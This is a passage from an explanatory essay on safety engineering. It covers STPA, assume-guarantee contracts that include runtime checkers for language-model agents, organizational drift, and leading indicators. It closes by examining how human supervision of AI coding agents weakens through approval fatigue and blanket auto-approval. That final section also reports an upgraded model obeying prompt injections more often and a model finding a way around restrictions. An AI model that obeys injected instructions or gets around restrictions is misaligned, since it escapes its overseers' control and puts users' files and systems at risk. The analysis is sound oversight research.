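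Harel is right about exhaustive analysis, but the work in ordinary STPA grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of commands. The reactor table had two commands and four headings, which made eight cells. A plant with 200 commands would have 800 cells. If each cell contained two dangerous situations, each with five possible causes, the team would have 8,000 scenarios to consider, which is still a lot of work. Leveson replies that engineers can begin STPA before a detailed design exists, when they have only a few broad commands to analyse. They can then change the design to remove a hazard before it leads to hundreds of detailed scenarios. Teams that apply STPA to a finished plant lose much of this advantage.

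One of Harel's examples also suggests that STPA can deal with some of the surprises he worries about. Near Kandahar in 2001, changing the battery in a GPS unit reset it and replaced the coordinates of a Taliban target with the unit's own position. An STPA analyst could have found this wrong process model by asking what the unit would store after losing power.

STPA gives a team little help in ranking thousands of scenarios, whereas FMEA has a step for this. Sulaman and colleagues describe a version in which the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 125. The resulting ranking is not always sensible. If two failures are equally detectable, a very unlikely crash (severity 5 × probability 1) ranks level with a frequent event that has no impact (severity 1 × probability 5). The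 detectability scale, as they describe it, also gives higher scores to problems that existing controls are more likely to detect, which would raise the priority of problems that are already better controlled.

Nuclear engineers have tried to get the benefits of both approaches by adding the unsafe commands found by STPA to fault trees. The trees then show which combinations of digital and physical problems would cause an accident, and can include probabilities where engineers have them.

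### How many hazards remain?

None of these comparisons can show that a list of hazards is complete. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) had two independent teams analyse a planned autonomous ship, and could judge how complete each analysis was only relative to the other. A hazard that both teams missed would not affect the result.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. We can treat the collision avoidance study in the same way. The STPA analyst "marked" 22 hazards. The FMEA analyst then "caught" 19, after merging the entries that matched a single STPA hazard, and 11 of these had marks. If 11/19 of all the hazards had marks, the total would be about

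22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, which would leave eight that neither found. This is a rough guess because it assumes that whether one method finds a hazard is unrelated to whether the other does. The true number is higher if some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, and lower if each method is good at finding what the other misses.

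Researchers could get a firmer answer by planting known flaws in a realistic design and counting how many each team found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of known flaws to check their results against. The test would still cover only the kinds of flaw that the researchers thought to plant.

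## Assume-guarantee contracts and the composition of safety

Engineers using STPA look for missing rules by examining how a whole system is controlled. With the assume-guarantee approach, introduced earlier as an alternative to Black and Koopman's subgoals, they start from the components and calculate how the assembled system will behave. This approach is the strongest reply to the claim that system safety cannot be built from component guarantees, because its guarantees, unlike a reliability figure for a valve, include information about how the parts affect one another.

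### What a contract contains

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's environment and G is the behaviour the component guarantees if A is true. A component *implements* the contract if A ⇒ G ("if A, then G") is true of everything it can do. An *environment* is valid if it satisfies A.

An imaginary chemical reactor can serve as an example. It has two contracts:

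- The reaction releases at most 80 kW of heat, assuming that cooling removes at least 100 kW.
- The cooling controller guarantees at least 100 kW of cooling whenever the reaction is under way, and assumes nothing.

If cooling drops to 99 kW, the reaction could release 1,000 kW without violating its contract, because the contract covers only what happens while the assumption holds. A contract with an impossible assumption, such as cooling that is both above 100 kW and below 50 kW, is useless because every component implements it, however dangerous. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore checks that each contract is *compatible*, meaning that some environment could satisfy its assumption, and *consistent*, meaning that some component could implement it.

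One contract *refines* another if a component that implements it can safely take the other's place. Formally, (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if

A₂ ⇒ A₁ and (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂).

A replacement component refines the original if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much wherever the original's assumptions hold. A controller that always provides 120 kW of cooling refines the one above, but one that does so only when the river water is below 15 degrees does not, because it adds an assumption. An engineer who has checked refinement can change suppliers without analysing the whole plant again.

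### Combining two contracts

Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the standard formula for composing two contracts. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the combined system has

assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

guarantee: (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂).

The system's guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The system's assumption is satisfied if both components' assumptions hold, or if a component breaks its guarantee while its own assumption holds. Working components never do the latter, but including that case removes from the system's assumption anything that one component already guarantees to the other.

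In the reactor, let the reaction be component 1 and the controller component 2. A₁ and G₂ are then both "cooling is at least 100 kW", and A₂ is always true. The term A₁ ∧ A₂ reduces to A₁, and A₂ ∧ ¬G₂ reduces to "cooling is below 100 kW". One of these must be true, so the combined system assumes nothing. It guarantees at least 100 kW of cooling and at most 80 kW of heating. Heat leaves at least 20 kW faster than the reaction produces it, so a reactor that starts below its temperature limit cannot overheat.

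The calculation can also reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. Narter and colleagues used software to compose contracts for a car's emergency braking system, with partly invented figures. A supervisor program treats the road as clear when the nearest obstacle is more than 15 metres away, and tells the car to keep moving. At 16 metres, it may command a speed as low as 1.6 metres per second, but the component that moves the car assumes a command of at least 2 metres per second. The calculation showed that the two components are compatible only if the supervisor never treats the road as clear when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away.

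Since the supervisor counts everything beyond 15 metres as clear, no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 metres away. Real traffic won't reliably meet that condition, so an engineer would have to change one of the components. The problem was not visible in either contract alone, and the software found it in about a second.

The software can also work backward. Given a goal for the whole system and the contract of one component, it calculates the *quotient*, a contract for the missing component that would be enough to meet the goal. In the braking example, the car must stay at least one metre from the obstacle over the next second, and its actual speed may exceed the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second. If the obstacle is d metres away, the supervisor must command at most d − 1.5 metres per second. Black and Koopman wanted to derive subgoals of this kind from a system goal. The quotient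 is provably sufficient as long as the model of the car is right.

### When components rely on each other

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump breaks if the reactor gets hotter than 90 degrees. The reactor stays below 90 degrees because the pump works, and the pump works because the reactor stays below 90 degrees. This reasoning looks circular, and a careless version of it would be invalid.

The sound version depends on time. The reactor starts at 60 degrees with full cooling. If either guarantee ever failed, there would be a first moment when one did. But each component meets its guarantee at the next moment as long as the other has met its own up to now, so neither can be the first to fail, and neither ever fails.

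The argument works only if both guarantees hold at the start and each program relies only on the other's earlier answers. If each program instead guarantees a correct answer only when the other's answer *at the same instant* is correct, both can be wrong without either violating its contract.

Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2002) gives an example from TTA, a computer network architecture for safety-critical systems. Keeping the computers' clocks synchronized requires a list of which computers are working, and producing that list requires synchronized clocks. This circular dependency is harmless because the list at one moment depends on the clocks at the moment before.

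He recommends a general rule due to the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan. If p and q are the two guarantees, one component must satisfy

¬(p U ¬q),

where U means "until". This says that q can fail only after p has already failed. The other component must satisfy the same formula with p and q exchanged, and it follows that p and q both hold forever. Rushby checked the rule for two components with a theorem prover. Other researchers showed that it is incomplete, which means that some true conclusions cannot be reached with it unless the engineer adds auxiliary properties. He doubts that this matters much in practice.

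The argument works for safety properties because their violations happen at a definite moment. It can fail for liveness properties. Suppose two programs each guarantee to send a message eventually, assuming that the other eventually sends one. Both could wait forever without violating their contracts, because neither's assumption would be true. This failure also has no first moment to reason about, since a message could always still come later.

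### An alarm routine that keeps its contract

Now suppose the original reactor also has an alarm routine. Its contract, like the instruction to the computer in Kletz's example, is to hold every valve in its current position after an alarm. The cooling controller starts each batch at 30 kW and raises cooling to 100 kW during the minute after the catalyst enters, before the reaction gets going. If an alarm sounds at the beginning of that minute, the routine freezes cooling at 30 kW. Once the reaction releases 80 kW, the net heating is

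80 − 30 = 50 kW.

If it takes 500 kJ to warm the reactor and its contents by one degree, the temperature rises by 50/500 = 0.1 degrees a second, or six degrees a minute. The actual rise is likely to be faster, because the contract limits the reaction to 80 kW only when it has full cooling, and reactions generally speed up as they get hotter.

Rushby describes the general pattern, which he calls an *unanticipated interaction*. Engineers have verified that components X and Y together deliver a property P, and that X and Z together deliver a property Q. With ∥ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "delivers",

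X ∥ Y ⊢ P and X ∥ Z ⊢ Q, but X ∥ Y ∥ Z ⊬ P.

Here X is the reaction, Y is the cooling controller and Z is the alarm routine. P is "the reactor does not overheat" and Q is "the valves stay still after an alarm".

In contract theory this should be impossible, because adding a component can only rule out behaviours. Whatever is true of the reaction and the controller should remain true when the alarm routine joins them. It fails in the plant because the controller's contract was wrong. The contract omitted the assumption that no other program would set the water valve, without which the controller could not guarantee 100 kW. Rushby also calls these cases "overlooked assumptions". If an engineer adds the assumption and composes all three contracts, the resulting system is safe only if no alarm sounds during the critical minute. No plant manager could promise that, so someone would have to change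 the alarm routine.

Rushby calls his other pattern an *unanticipated requirement*. Engineers verify that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it fails because it lacks a property S that nobody thought about. The reactor has this problem even without the alarm routine. The contracts that prove it cannot overheat during normal running also imply that cooling always exceeds heating by at least 20 kW, so the temperature keeps falling by at least 2.4 degrees a minute. If the reactor gets too cold, unreacted chemicals can accumulate and later react all at once.

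Rushby points out that anyone who tried to verify S would have found the failure, but someone writing the cooling controller's contract would have no reason to mention unreacted chemicals.

### Conditions for composition

In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby wants each property guaranteed for a component to meet two conditions. It must be meaningful at the component's interface, so that engineers can check it on that component alone, and it must combine with the other properties to imply something about the system. "Cooling is at least 100 kW" meets both conditions. "The reactor does not overheat" fails the first for the cooling controller, since overheating also depends on the reaction. "The controller has well-organized code" may be easy to check, but it fails the second because it doesn't combine with anything to yield a limit on temperature.

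He also requires that components can affect one another only through their known interfaces, even when one of them is faulty or under attack. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, make the connections part of the proof. Engineers must show that the parts' guarantees, together with the system's assumption, imply the assumption of every part. They must also show that the parts' guarantees imply the system's guarantee. For the reactor, this requires a diagram that includes the connection from the alarm routine to the water valve. If the diagram omits that connection, the proof may be correct, but it doesn't apply to the actual plant.

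Aircraft designers use *partitioning* to block unwanted connections between programs. Modern aircraft run several functions on shared computers, so a faulty program could overwrite another's memory, use up processor time or flood the network with messages. Partitioning makes the programs behave as though each had its own computer. Rushby argues that a team needs partitioning even if it has proved its own software correct, because other teams' software may be wrong and random hardware faults can affect any program.

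Partitioning would not have protected the reactor, because the alarm routine and the cooling controller could run on separate computers and still command the same valve. Rushby calls this interaction through the *plant*, meaning the physical equipment that the software controls. One of his examples is a Concorde taking off from Paris in 2000. A tyre burst, debris struck the wing, and fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire. An engineer specifying a tyre's interface would be unlikely to include the fuel tanks.

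Components also need to behave acceptably when their assumptions fail, which an ordinary contract doesn't cover. In his 2002 slides, Rushby proposes a graded series of guarantees, from normal operation down to a bare minimum. If a component's internal faults and the guarantees it receives are all at a given level or better, it must also guarantee that level or better. This prevents a domino effect in which one component's partial failure degrades a second, which then makes the first worse. In the reactor, a fallback contract might require the catalyst valve to close within five seconds if cooling falls below 100 kW.

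### Finding the missing assumptions

Two companies that design components separately will rarely make assumptions and guarantees that match. Rushby says a match takes good fortune or "unusual prescience". He suggests using software, while the design is still a sketch, to work out the weakest assumptions under which a component does its job.

Rushby demonstrated this on a *self-checking pair*, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors receive the same input and perform the same calculation. A checker passes on the result if they agree and signals a fault if they don't. Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches for ways a design could violate a stated property, to see whether the pair could pass on a wrong result without signalling a fault. Each time it found a way, he added an assumption to exclude it and ran the search again. After he had added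 four assumptions, the search found no more.

Two of the assumptions exclude double faults, such as both processors breaking and giving the same wrong answer. The other two concern faults in the part that delivers the input to both processors, which may be as simple as a solder joint. A bad joint can weaken a signal so that one processor reads it as a 1 and the other as a 0. The processors then work from different inputs but may reach the same wrong answer. Rushby eliminated this case by having each processor send the checker its input along with its answer. The remaining assumption is that the joint never delivers the *same* wrong input to both processors. Whoever uses the pair has to decide whether such a fault is likely enough to matter.

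The example shows how much of the search can be automated. The model checker found a case that an engineer could easily miss, but it covered only the parts and faults that Rushby had included. For simplicity, he had assumed that the checker itself never fails.

Contracts let engineers reuse a component's proof in many systems and discover some conflicts before anything exists to test. Someone still has to establish the following by other means:

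- The system's own assumption is true wherever people use the system.
- Each real component implements its contract.
- The model includes every way in which the components can affect one another.
- The system's guarantee excludes every loss that people care about.

Rushby leaves such questions to the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Hazard analysis also tries to answer the last two, so a team that uses contracts still needs STPA, HAZOP or a similar method. A team could write many of its STPA results as contracts.

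### Contracts for components that learn

It is especially hard to show that a component implements its contract if it is a neural network, because engineers usually can't prove much about what the network will do in the real world. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, respond by attaching a probability to each contract. An engineer can support a contract with a formal proof, with simulated tests, or by assuming it. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

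p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two contracts that each hold 99 percent of the time therefore give at least 98 percent together.

Vin and colleagues applied this to an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The system uses the median of the three distance readings, so if two of them are accurate, the median is accurate. The radar's maker guarantees accurate readings when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees them when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the system gets an accurate distance whatever the camera reports. These conditions covered 35 percent of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65 percent.

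After eight hours, the contract method gave 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps its distance at least 94.59 percent of the time. Testing the whole system without the sensor guarantees gave only 91.55 percent in the same time, a figure the contract method had already beaten after 15 minutes. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the figures were 99.81 percent with contracts and 99.61 percent without.

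The improvement is real, but it depends on assumptions. The researchers assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees were true, that full braking would slow the car as specified at least 99 percent of the time, and that their separate pieces of evidence were independent. If the radar guarantee were false on real roads, the failures would occur in the situations that nobody had tested. The results apply only to the simulation, which used the true distance with a little random noise in place of a camera's neural network. A bound of 94.59 percent still allows the braking system to fail in about one situation in eighteen.

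Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, enforce contracts instead of estimating how often they hold. Their agents learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each agent has a *shield*, a program that blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow corridor, where the only danger is that both will enter. If each robot's shield has to account for anything the other might do, it must always make its robot wait, and neither ever gets through. But if one robot has a contract to wait, the other's shield can let its robot enter.

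The researchers' software checks all the agents' contracts together by looking for a set of states from which every permitted combination of actions leads only to states in the set. Agents that start in the set stay in it, by the same step-by-step argument that works for the reactor and its pump. In the largest environments, the software considered up to 12,001 combinations of contracts and certified up to 390 as safe.

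One of the six simulated environments has two agents that stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. Without contracts, the shields had to keep the runner away from the doors, because the other agents might step off their plates. Contracts that required those agents to stay on their plates allowed the runner through. In the environments where ordinary separate shields could enforce the full safety rule, agents with contracts earned more reward.

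This guarantee is stronger than ScenicProver's because it covers every possible run, not just most of them. But it requires a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety and a working shield on every agent. The proof would not apply if a person walked into the corridor and the model did not include people.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Nobody can write a complete finite model of a language-model agent, a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use. Xiao and colleagues instead write contracts about the agent's visible actions, mainly its tool calls. For an agent that handles refunds, the contract might assume that the company's policy service provides valid authorization limits, and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the limit. A simple program with no language model in it checks each call and blocks any that would break the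 contract.

The checker distinguishes a failed assumption from a violated guarantee, so if the policy service stops providing valid limits, engineers can see that they need to repair the service and not the agent. No single action can violate a liveness guarantee, such as a guarantee that every complaint eventually gets a reply. The agent could still reply later, so the checker can report a failure only when the session ends.

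Xiao and colleagues found that their system performed competitively on four benchmarks with other safeguards, including language models that judge an agent's behaviour, and checked each call orders of magnitude faster. But it can enforce only rules that somebody has written, so a refund within the limit would pass even if it went to the wrong customer, unless another contract covered that. The researchers describe their work as a first step toward composing agents' contracts, so it doesn't yet test whether guarantees about several agents add up to a guarantee about the whole system.

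*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compose guarantees within a single agent. Its example is a service robot that visits residents in their rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer checks its plan against its instructions and the rules of the home. Another uses sensor data to determine whether the robot is approved to operate in the current conditions. The last controls its speed and force as it moves. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

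If the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each probability is 99 percent, the result is at least 97 percent. The system needs all three layers to meet their guarantees, so a very good layer can't make up for a bad one.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that is supposed to improve this bound by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. That formula is wrong. Suppose a single fault disables all three layers at once, with a probability of 10 percent, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each layer works 90 percent of the time, and each pair fails together 10 percent of the time. The formula gives

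0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1,

which would mean that the robot is perfectly safe, although it fails one time in ten. The formula should also subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. The mistake matters because, as the researchers themselves note, several layers may depend on the same language model and fail for the same reason.

Even with the right formula, engineers would struggle to measure the probabilities that go into it. Each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent tests don't apply. Engineers also have to measure these probabilities again whenever a developer updates the language model. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their scheme to single agents because it has no way to certify the messages that agents send one another.

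They would like to replace ordinary contracts, which guarantee nothing once an assumption fails, with *robust contracts*, in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only slightly. That requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which nobody has developed for language-model agents. Until someone does, the people who run the robot have to notice when its assumptions stop being true. A care home could make an assumption false by changing its rest hours, without any change to the robot.

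## How organizations drift toward unsafe operation

A hazard analysis or a proof describes a system at one point in time, usually before anyone has worked with it for long. Suppose engineers correct the alarm rule at the batch reactor and show that the plant is safe, provided that technicians calibrate the flow meter every month and two operators watch each batch. Over the next few years, the technicians find that the meter is almost always accurate and start calibrating it every three months. A manager sees two operators with little to do and moves one to another unit. The engineers' reasoning is still correct, but the plant no longer meets the conditions it depends on, so it no longer shows that the plant is safe.

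Safety researchers call an organization's gradual movement toward unsafe operation *drift*. Each step looks reasonable to the people who take it, but together the steps use up the *safety margin*, the distance between how a system operates and the point at which it becomes hazardous.

### Three boundaries

The best-known model of drift comes from the same 1997 paper in which Rasmussen described safety as a control problem. He pictured all the ways of running an organization as a space with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the boundary of economic failure goes out of business. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, its staff cannot or will not keep up, and if it crosses the boundary of safe performance, accidents happen. In *Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call the organization's current position in this space its *operating point*.

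The operating point moves constantly because staff adjust how they work to suit the day. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random Brownian motion of gas molecules. But managers favour the variations that save money, and workers favour the ones that save effort. Both preferences push practice away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so toward the boundary of safe performance.

Managers can see rising costs in the accounts, and workers can feel that they are tired, but the boundary of safe operation is harder to see. A dangerous plant usually has several defences, so breaking one of them has no visible effect. An operator may skip a check because an interlock would catch any mistake, while a technician in another department disables the interlock because the operator always checks. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate over time where cost pressure dominates.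 Eventually a normal variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

He does not blame this on unusually careless workers. He observes that people practically never follow written rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Whoever writes an instruction thinks about one task at a time, but the worker has several to do at once. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice.

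*Going Solid* applies the model to hospitals. Empty beds cost money, but they also let a hospital cope with a sudden rush of patients. Once every bed is full, a patient can't leave the operating theatre until someone leaves intensive care, and that person has to wait for a bed on a ward. The hospital has moved closer to the boundary even if every doctor and nurse is as careful as before.

### How Bhopal lost its defences

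Before the gas leak of 1984, the pesticide plant at Bhopal was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, ordered cuts without considering how they might conflict with safety (Leveson, 2015, *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*).

The operating manual required that the methyl isocyanate tanks be no more than half full and that a refrigeration unit keep the chemical cool. The staff stopped following both requirements. When they turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. This would have prevented constant alarms from a tank that was now always warm, but it also removed the early warning of a reaction. The company cut maintenance and training, and when workers in critical jobs called in sick, nobody replaced them.

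Two years before the disaster, auditors found that alarms, the gas scrubber and the flare tower were broken or inadequate. They also reported leaking valves, bad pressure gauges, and workers who cleaned filters without inserting slip blinds, the metal plates that seal off a pipe. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected these problems. A year before the disaster, a similar accident killed one person, and the plant kept operating the same way.

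The leak began when water entered a tank. Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker put it there deliberately, which matters a great deal for assigning blame but less for Rasmussen's argument. However the water got in, the refrigeration should have slowed the reaction, the alarm should have revealed it, and the scrubber and flare should have dealt with much of the gas. The plant had lost all these defences before that night.

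### Normalization, practical drift and drift into failure

Three other writers explain in different ways how people come to accept a shrinking margin.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had designed the joints of the booster rockets assuming that hot gas would not damage their rubber seals. When they found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, judged it tolerable and continued flying. They took each safe return as further evidence that damaged seals were acceptable. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, but their shared idea of what was normal had changed.

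Leveson adds that the shuttle's designers had treated the two seals in a joint as independent. Tests disproved this years before the accident, but nobody recorded the result in the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision.

Scott Snook used the term *practical drift* to explain how US fighters came to shoot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes it as the uncoupling of local practice from the central design as units adapt rules to their own circumstances. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely used the wrong electronic identification code inside the no-fly zone. Such habits did no harm while the Army and Air Force units had little to do with each other, but they became dangerous when the aircraft met and each crew relied on the others to follow the original plan.

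Safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses *drift into failure* for a broader process that also includes suppliers and regulators. One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a worn screw in its tail gave way, killing all 88 people on board. The interval between lubrications of that screw had grown in several steps from 300 flight hours to about 2,550. Each new interval seemed reasonable because the previous one had caused no trouble. The regulator's acceptance of the longer intervals helped make them look safe.

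These theories overlap, but they suggest different remedies. The engineers Vaughan studied had the evidence but needed someone outside the group to question their interpretation. The units Snook studied each knew their own habits but needed to learn about the others'. In Dekker's case, someone had to compare the current interval with the original 300 hours, not just with the previous interval. All of these remedies could have helped at Bhopal, but the company also failed to act on an audit that spelled out the problems.

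### A shrinking margin in numbers

A simple calculation shows why people inside an organization may not notice drift. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the idea. Suppose a plant starts with a safety margin of 10 units and loses an average of 0.2 units a week. The margin also goes up and down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 unit a week. If we treat the movement as continuous, the expected time until the margin reaches zero is

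10 / 0.2 = 50 weeks,

and the standard deviation of that time is

√(10 × 1² / 0.2³) ≈ 35 weeks.

About one in seven such plants would reach the boundary within 20 weeks, and about one in twelve would still be safe after 100 weeks. Two identical plants could therefore have very different safety records by luck alone.

The trend is also hard to detect. In ten weeks the margin shrinks by 2 units on average, but the random changes have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so roughly a quarter of the time the margin would end up wider than it started. The expected loss would take 100 weeks to reach twice the standard deviation of the random changes, and by then most of the plants would already have crossed the boundary. These figures also assume that managers can measure the margin exactly, which they usually can't.

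Either doubling the margin to 20 units or halving the weekly loss to 0.1 would double the expected time to 100 weeks. Rasmussen warns that people tend to use up a wider margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. If a safety campaign cancelled the trend, random variation would still take the plant over the boundary eventually. But if managers kept widening the margin by an average of 0.2 units a week, the chance of ever crossing the boundary would fall to e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. This fits Rasmussen's remark that a safety campaign works only as long as it keeps pushing against the pressures of the job.

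In a real organization, the weekly loss would not be constant. A near miss might frighten managers into spending more on maintenance, while a long quiet period might persuade them to spend less. Researchers have built simulations of Rasmussen's model to explore such changing pressures. These simulations reproduce the drift he described, and in them the limit people regard as acceptable can move with their behaviour. My illustration keeps the boundary fixed.

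Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that Rasmussen's diagram has no units or measurable boundaries, and proposes a way to supply them for software. When one program's request to another fails, the first program can try again. Retries allow many failed requests to succeed but add to the load on the system, so engineers may want to limit them. Krasnovsky measured retries as a share of all attempts. Each of two test runs had 100 first attempts and 20 retries, a share of 16.7 percent against a limit of 50 percent. The share had been falling in one run and rising in the other, which the current figure alone could not show.

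Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20 percent. The margin fell from about 33 percentage points to 3, although the software's behavior had not changed. Engineers who record past limits as well as past measurements can tell whether a margin changed because of the limit or because of the software's behavior. They also have to keep their definitions up to date. In eight test runs during which components split, merged or changed, a monitor that kept the original definitions gave 48 wrong results about whether the software was within its limits, while one with updated definitions gave none.

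The method does not measure the organizational pressures in Rasmussen's model. Krasnovsky chose the limits for the tests and has not yet shown that crossing them leads to failures, or that the measured direction predicts what the software will do next.

### Turning assumptions into warnings

Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. In a separate conference paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he also asked designers to state the preconditions of safe operation more explicitly and communicate them better to the operating organization. Leveson's *leading indicators* are a detailed proposal for doing this.

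A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies have spent decades looking for general ones, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks, but Leveson thinks the effort has produced little. She writes in her 2026 paper that counting leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, and by her account none of them helped to predict the accident.

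She proposes to monitor the assumptions on which engineers based their judgment that a system was safe. The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed mainly to help the US Army plan for an uncertain future. Leveson divides the assumptions into three types:

- The models and assumptions behind the original design are correct.
- People build, operate and maintain the system as the designers expected.
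- Later changes in the system or its environment do not make the assumptions false.

For each assumption, a team decides what to check, when to check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. *Shaping actions*, such as adding an interlock that makes two events happen in the right order, help keep an assumption true. *Hedging actions* prepare for the case where it fails. The team can also set *signposts*, which are expected changes that trigger a planned response. At the batch reactor, a new catalyst supplier could be a signpost for repeating the chemical tests. Repeating them might have prevented the Moerdijk explosion.

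Leveson shows how an airline could check a design assumption about TCAS, the collision avoidance system on the planes at Überlingen. Pilots can turn off its commands to climb or descend so the commands don't distract them at critical moments. The designers assumed that pilots would do this only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. The airline could look for crews who leave the commands off at other times.

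She also identifies assumptions that were already false before the Überlingen collision, including that two controllers would be on duty at night and that airlines were training pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflicted with a controller's. Apparently nobody was making sure this training happened. Anyone who had checked either assumption could have found the problem without foreseeing the collision.

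Leveson decides which assumptions deserve attention by asking whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. One reason is that people give dramatic events too much weight and have trouble imagining how small changes add up. But nearly any assumption about human behaviour could fail, so the list may become as long and as hard to rank as the results of STPA. Leveson replies that occasional checks take few resources, and that every indicator should correspond to a particular assumption and a planned action.

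### Watching people supervise AI

AI agents offer an unusual chance to measure drift, because software can record every decision their supervisors make. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, but this protects the user only if they read the request.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after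 50 or more earlier requests.

This looks like Rasmussen's gradient of least effort operating within a few hours. However, some of the decline may come from differences between people, because those who approve quickly may get through more requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

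The company's usage data show a slower change, over weeks, in how many users let the agent run some commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing this, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A programmer who has approved a hundred harmless Python scripts may reasonably decide to allow Python in general, but that rule would also allow a script that deletes every file on the computer.

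In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. The researchers warn that frequent approval may reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could have missed the danger.

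People can refuse fewer of an agent's requests without supervising it less. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that supervision changes form rather than simply disappearing. An experienced user may watch the agent's overall progress and step in when something looks wrong. This could work well for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it won't stop a single command that deletes a database in a second.

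*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests leading indicators of weakening oversight. One is that people spend less time on each review while approving the same share of requests. Another is that reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A company could also repeat Anthropic's experiment regularly with harmless test requests, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice.

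Assumptions can also fail because the AI model changes while the safeguards around it stay the same. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer who replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1. In tests, the agent's resistance to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, fell from 94 to 71 percent, so attacks succeeded nearly five times as often. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, which makes it more useful but also more likely to obey hidden ones. The result comes from one customer's agent, and Zang's employer sells such tests. OpenAI reports a related problem with a more persistent model, which found a way around restrictions that had made earlier models give up.

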